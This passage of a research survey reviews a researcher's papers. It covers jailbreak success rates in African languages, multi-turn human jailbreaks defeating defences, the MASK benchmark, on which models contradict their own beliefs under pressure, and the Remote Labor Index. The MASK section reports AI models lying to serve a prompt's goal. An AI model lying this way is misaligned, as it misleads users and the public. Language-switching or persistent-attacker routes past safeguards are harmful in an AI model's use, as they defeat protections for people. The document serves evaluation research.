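The 2023 numbers come from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The best recent comparison is *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in seven African languages. One part of the benchmark closely resembles the GPT-4 study. It uses 100 harmful English requests, translated by machine and then corrected by people. The table gives attack success rates on that part, in percent.

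| Model | English | Average of seven African languages | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 22 (Amharic) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 8 (Yoruba) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 10 (isiXhosa) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 14 (Igbo) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 58 (Yoruba) |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 19 | 30 (Yoruba) |

The strongest models in the table have nearly closed the gap on requests of this kind. GPT-5.2 answered 1% of them in isiXhosa, a close relative of Zulu. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that is unlikely to explain the drop from GPT-4's 53% in Zulu. The gap remains for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as the others in English, but it answered more requests in Yoruba than GPT-4 had in Zulu.

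The benchmark also includes versions of the 100 requests adapted to refer to African institutions and places, and these got through more often. GPT-5.2's rate rose to 7% in English and about 11% in the African languages. A test that only translates American requests therefore makes models look safer than they are.

Akinode and colleagues found that refusals still fell more than harmful answers rose. Across all 16 models and all the requests, refusals dropped from 78% in English to 63% in African languages, while harmful answers rose from 16% to 17%. Most of the difference came from off-target replies by models that seemed not to understand. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 76% of requests in English and 54% in African languages, but gave harmful answers about 2% of the time in both.

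*LSR* (2026), which counts only refusals, reports that they fall from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. The drop seems similar to GPT-4's in 2023, but some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been confused rather than harmful.

Automatic judges add more uncertainty. The model that scored answers for *TukaBench* agreed with the majority of native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, so small differences between models mean little. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, the researchers' own evaluator found more refusals than the standard one, perhaps because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

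Research attention has changed more slowly than the best models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures how refusals differ between English and Somali, cites a 2025 survey that found safety research still strongly centred on English.

### LexC-Gen: writing sentences to fit a dictionary

In the GPT-4 study, Menghini and two co-authors exposed a consequence of scarce data. A few months later, the same three addressed the scarcity itself with *LexC-Gen* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2024, Findings of EMNLP), which generates training data for languages that have no labelled examples.

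Many of these languages do have a bilingual dictionary. The usual method was to take labelled English sentences and replace each word with its dictionary translation. This works badly because the dictionaries are small and general. A film review is full of words that the dictionary lacks, and most of the dictionary's own words never come up in the reviews. LexC-Gen turns the procedure round and writes new English sentences out of words the dictionary contains:

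1. The program picks a random set of English words from the dictionary and a label, such as "negative".
2. A language model writes an English text that fits the label and uses as many of the words as possible. The researchers used BLOOMZ, an open model, after training it for this on a few hundred examples.
3. A small classifier trained on real English data guesses the label of each text. The program throws the text away if the guess doesn't match.
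4. The program replaces each English word with its dictionary translation and leaves the word in English if there is none.

The output then serves as training data for a classifier in the target language. It reads poorly because the word order stays English, about a third of the words have no translation, and the program chooses at random when a word has several translations. The researchers suggest that these flaws matter little for judging the mood or topic of a text, which depends more on the words than on the grammar.

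They tested sentiment classification in seven local languages of Indonesia, including Acehnese and Balinese, and topic classification in ten other languages, including Ewe, Fijian and Guarani. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the same classifier trained on different data.

| Training data | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.8 | 41.2 |
| Existing data translated word for word, plus English | 64.4 | 50.6 |
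| LexC-Gen | 70.0 | 59.5 |
| Expert translations | 71.0 | 61.6 |

On average, LexC-Gen improved on word-for-word translation by 5.6 points for sentiment and 8.9 for topics, and came close to expert translations. In Guarani, one of the languages in the GPT-4 study, it beat the expert translations by 3 points, but in Tsonga it trailed them by almost 14. It needed about 75 times as much text as the experts supplied for sentiment and 30 times as much for topics, though one graphics processor can generate 100,000 examples in under a day.

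Generating more data was not enough to improve accuracy. When Yong and colleagues kept all 100,000 sentiment examples instead of discarding the mismatched ones, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.2%. When they had the model generate text without giving it words from the dictionary, the data covered only 62.5% of the dictionary's target-language entries instead of 92.8%, and accuracy also fell. GPT-4o did better than LexC-Gen on both tasks without any training data for them, though Yong and colleagues could not tell whether it had already been trained on the test sets.

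LexC-Gen narrows the performance gap between low-resource and high-resource languages but not the safety gap. The method might supply training data for a filter that flags harmful requests, since such a filter is a text classifier, but the authors did not try this. Detecting harm may also depend more on the meaning of a whole sentence than detecting sentiment does, and they list tasks of that kind as untested.

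Better language skills can make a model less safe for a time. In the GPT-4 study, about two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, and a model that understood those requests would have had to either refuse or comply. *TukaBench* found that, on Amharic requests written for African settings, Grok 4.3 gave far fewer off-target replies than Grok 3 but gave harmful answers more often, at 18% compared with 13%.

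## Scale AI: testing models' defences, honesty and work, 2024–2025

Affiliations on papers suggest that Menghini moved from Brown to Scale AI between March and August 2024. *If CLIP Could Talk* still listed Brown in March, and the August study of multi-turn jailbreaks is the earliest known paper to list Scale AI. The dates are approximate because affiliations can lag behind a change of job. Menghini's job title at Scale AI is unknown.

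Scale AI began by labelling data for other companies' AI systems, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. It also tests models for their developers and sells AI software to businesses and governments. In November 2023 it opened a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), led by Summer Yue, who had worked on Google's Bard chatbot. Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023) lists benchmarks, red teaming and automatic rating of models' answers among the lab's planned projects.

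SEAL also ran public leaderboards. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes the first four, which ranked 11 models on coding, Spanish, following instructions and school mathematics. Scale kept the questions private because, as Yue argued in *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*, models had become overfitted to the public test sets. A later agreement between the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI let developers have SEAL evaluate their models before release. Scale also depended on business from the frontier developers whose models it graded.

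Menghini probably worked in SEAL or closely with it, although Menghini's papers name only the company. Yue co-wrote the two main papers, and one was also co-written by Julian Michael, whom the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) lists as head of SEAL in April 2025.

### Human attackers and automated tests

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, on which Menghini is eighth of nine authors, tested whether defences that stop automated attacks also stop people who try to jailbreak a model over several messages. Human red teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with single-digit attack success rates in automated tests.

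The two figures are compatible because they describe different attackers. A low rate in an automated test shows that a defence stops that particular attack, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop a person who can change approach after a refusal. Skilled red teamers aren't typical users, so the 70% figure doesn't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary conversations. But a developer who wants to know whether a defence will stop a determined person has to test it with one. As in the GPT-4 language study, the safeguards had looked strong mainly in the conditions that developers usually tested.

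Menghini's other papers at Scale introduced benchmarks. *EnigmaEval* (February 2025), on which Menghini is third of ten authors, tests models on puzzles. The next benchmark, from March 2025, tests whether models lie.

### MASK: telling lies apart from mistakes

Menghini, of Scale AI, is one of four joint first authors of the MASK paper. The other three were at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that most earlier tests of honesty actually measured accuracy. A model that knows more facts does better on such a test even if it is just as willing to say things it knows are false.

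MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) uses a standard definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that someone else will believe it. Identifying a lie therefore requires knowing what the speaker believes, so MASK tests a model on the same fact twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that rewards a false answer.

#### How the test works

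MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that the researchers can check whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example contains a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The true rate was 11.4%. The test then has four steps:

1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with some other goal.
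2. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, it has no belief.
3. Another language model reads the replies and records how each one fills the gap. A vague reply such as "some people say" doesn't count as an answer.
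4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the truth, which gives accuracy.

Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press statement on behalf of an official who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared. The possible results include these:

| Answer to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
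|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasive | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief | No belief |

A model that believes the rate was below 5% and says so is honest but wrong. If it says the opposite, it is lying, even though its statement is true.

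MASK's prompts pressure models to lie in six ways. Some create a situation in which a well-known fact is inconvenient, and others give the model private facts along with a reason to hide them from the user. The rest invite it to repeat its own earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. The prompts avoid obvious fiction, disputed facts, and phrases like "new evidence suggests", which might change what the model believes instead of tempting it to lie. MASK counts only false statements, so a model can mislead by omission without penalty.

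#### Results

The researchers tested about 30 models. The table shows results for seven of them as percentages of all examples. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27.2 | 43.5 | 29.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
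| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Every model answered honestly in fewer than half the examples. A model that answered honestly once could still lie when given the same prompt again. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42.1%.

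The paper's overall honesty score is the share of examples in which a model did not lie, so models also get credit for evasion and ignorance. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest, at 86.9%, although it gave the fewest honest answers. It usually avoided lying by evading the question or having no belief to contradict.

This matters for the paper's finding that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues excluded the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and with ten runs per prompt it disappeared. There is good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models more honest, but much weaker evidence for the claim, in one of the paper's captions, that larger models become more dishonest.

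The lie rates also don't measure how often models lie in everyday use. The researchers wrote the prompts to induce lying, and one of their filters required that an AI respond deceptively. The results are more useful for comparing models, but only where the differences are large, because the researchers disagreed with the automatic scoring on about one in seven of the 150 examples they labelled by hand.

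Two attempts to reduce lying helped a little, raising the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 7% to 13%. One added an instruction to be honest, and the other trained the model's internal activity to resemble its activity when prompted to be honest. Later research on the same problem, such as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), uses MASK to measure honesty.

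#### Whether a model has beliefs

Language models can lie in MASK's sense only if they have beliefs. Ren and colleagues accept this and acknowledge that whether models have beliefs is still disputed. They respond partly by stipulating that a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another.

They also argue that these answers reflect something inside the model. They cite one study in which a model that had encoded the location of the Eiffel Tower used that fact across many prompts, and another in which a model trained on the board game Othello kept an internal representation of the board. In their own tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

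The consistency checks are weaker evidence of what a model believes than the research on models' internals. They show that a model gives a stable answer when asked neutrally, but a belief should also guide behaviour in other situations, and the neutral answer often doesn't guide what the model says in response to the pressure prompts. A sceptic could say that the model gives one answer as a helpful assistant and another as a press officer, and that neither is what it "really" thinks.

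Ren and colleagues tried to test this by taking GPT-4o out of its role and asking whether its previous reply had been a lie. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had marked as honest or as lies. This makes it less likely that the labels are an artefact of the scoring, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because a model could give the same answers by simply checking its earlier text against the facts.

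Intention is a bigger gap in the research than belief. The definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, but the researchers built that intention into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. A model that writes a false press statement at the request of a user who knows it is false isn't deceiving that user. It may just be following instructions, although the public would still be misled.

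Another experiment suggests that obedience isn't the whole explanation. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often on MASK, but the correlation was only moderate, and similar training could have produced both the preference and the behaviour.

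MASK shows, without relying on a theory of belief, that models often contradict the answers they give to neutral prompts when a task rewards doing so. This is a safety problem whether or not it should be called lying.

### The Remote Labor Index: paid work as a test

Menghini's last known paper from the Scale period, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), was another collaboration with the Center for AI Safety, and Menghini was again a joint first author. AI was improving quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was unclear how much of this progress carried over to paid work. The researchers therefore tested AI agents on real freelance projects.

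The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and, after several rounds of review, kept 240. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music, games and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the mean was $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private.

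An agent receives the brief and the files and delivers its work once, without client feedback. Three people compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

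#### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At publication in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality and 36% had missing parts. Some failures were basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

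Those results are now far out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which cites comparisons Anthropic published. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

Part of the increase came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. But better models probably account for most of the increase. Scores were still only about 4% in early 2026, after the researchers had extended the time limit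 and installed more software. In the mid-2026 tests, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, though it had three times the budget because it cost more to run.

#### How reliable the judging is

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, so the 2025 figure doesn't show that the much higher scores of 2026 are reliable. Evaluators also spent only 11 minutes on an average project, and Brand and Burnham worry that they may have judged superficial qualities instead of what a paying customer would care about.

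For now, automated judging is worse than human judging. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which agents were still bad at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

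#### What a high score would mean

The index excludes work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work that is hard to assess in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham observe that these exclusions tilt the index towards multimedia, and that its briefs are much tidier than those for most office work. If AI scores highly, they expect people to delegate more tasks to it and spend more time on planning and checking, as programmers already do.

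Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge these exclusions but argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have general skills that let it do new jobs too. The electronic calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved on to.

That argument is about an AI that can do all remote work, but the index can't show when such an AI exists because it leaves out the work that depends most on other people. A model could score highly on self-contained projects and still perform poorly in a particular workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On its page about the index, Epoch AI marks the benchmark's quality as "Not enough info".

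The index is still informative about the work it covers, because it uses real projects that people paid for and its standard is a professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, contrary to a common assumption about AI progress. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

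### Leaving Scale AI

The March 2025 MASK paper lists Menghini's affiliation as Scale AI. A note in the *Remote Labor Index*, from late October, describes Menghini's contribution as work done while at Scale AI, so Menghini left between those dates.

Meta invested in Scale AI in June 2025, and its founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Yue followed in July, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*. The note in the *Remote Labor Index* covers both of them and several other authors, including Michael.

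It is unknown whether these events had anything to do with Menghini's departure, or who Menghini's next employer was. Colleagues moved to Meta, but that is not evidence that Menghini did. In November 2025, Menghini's home page still described the postdoctoral post at Brown and didn't mention Scale AI.
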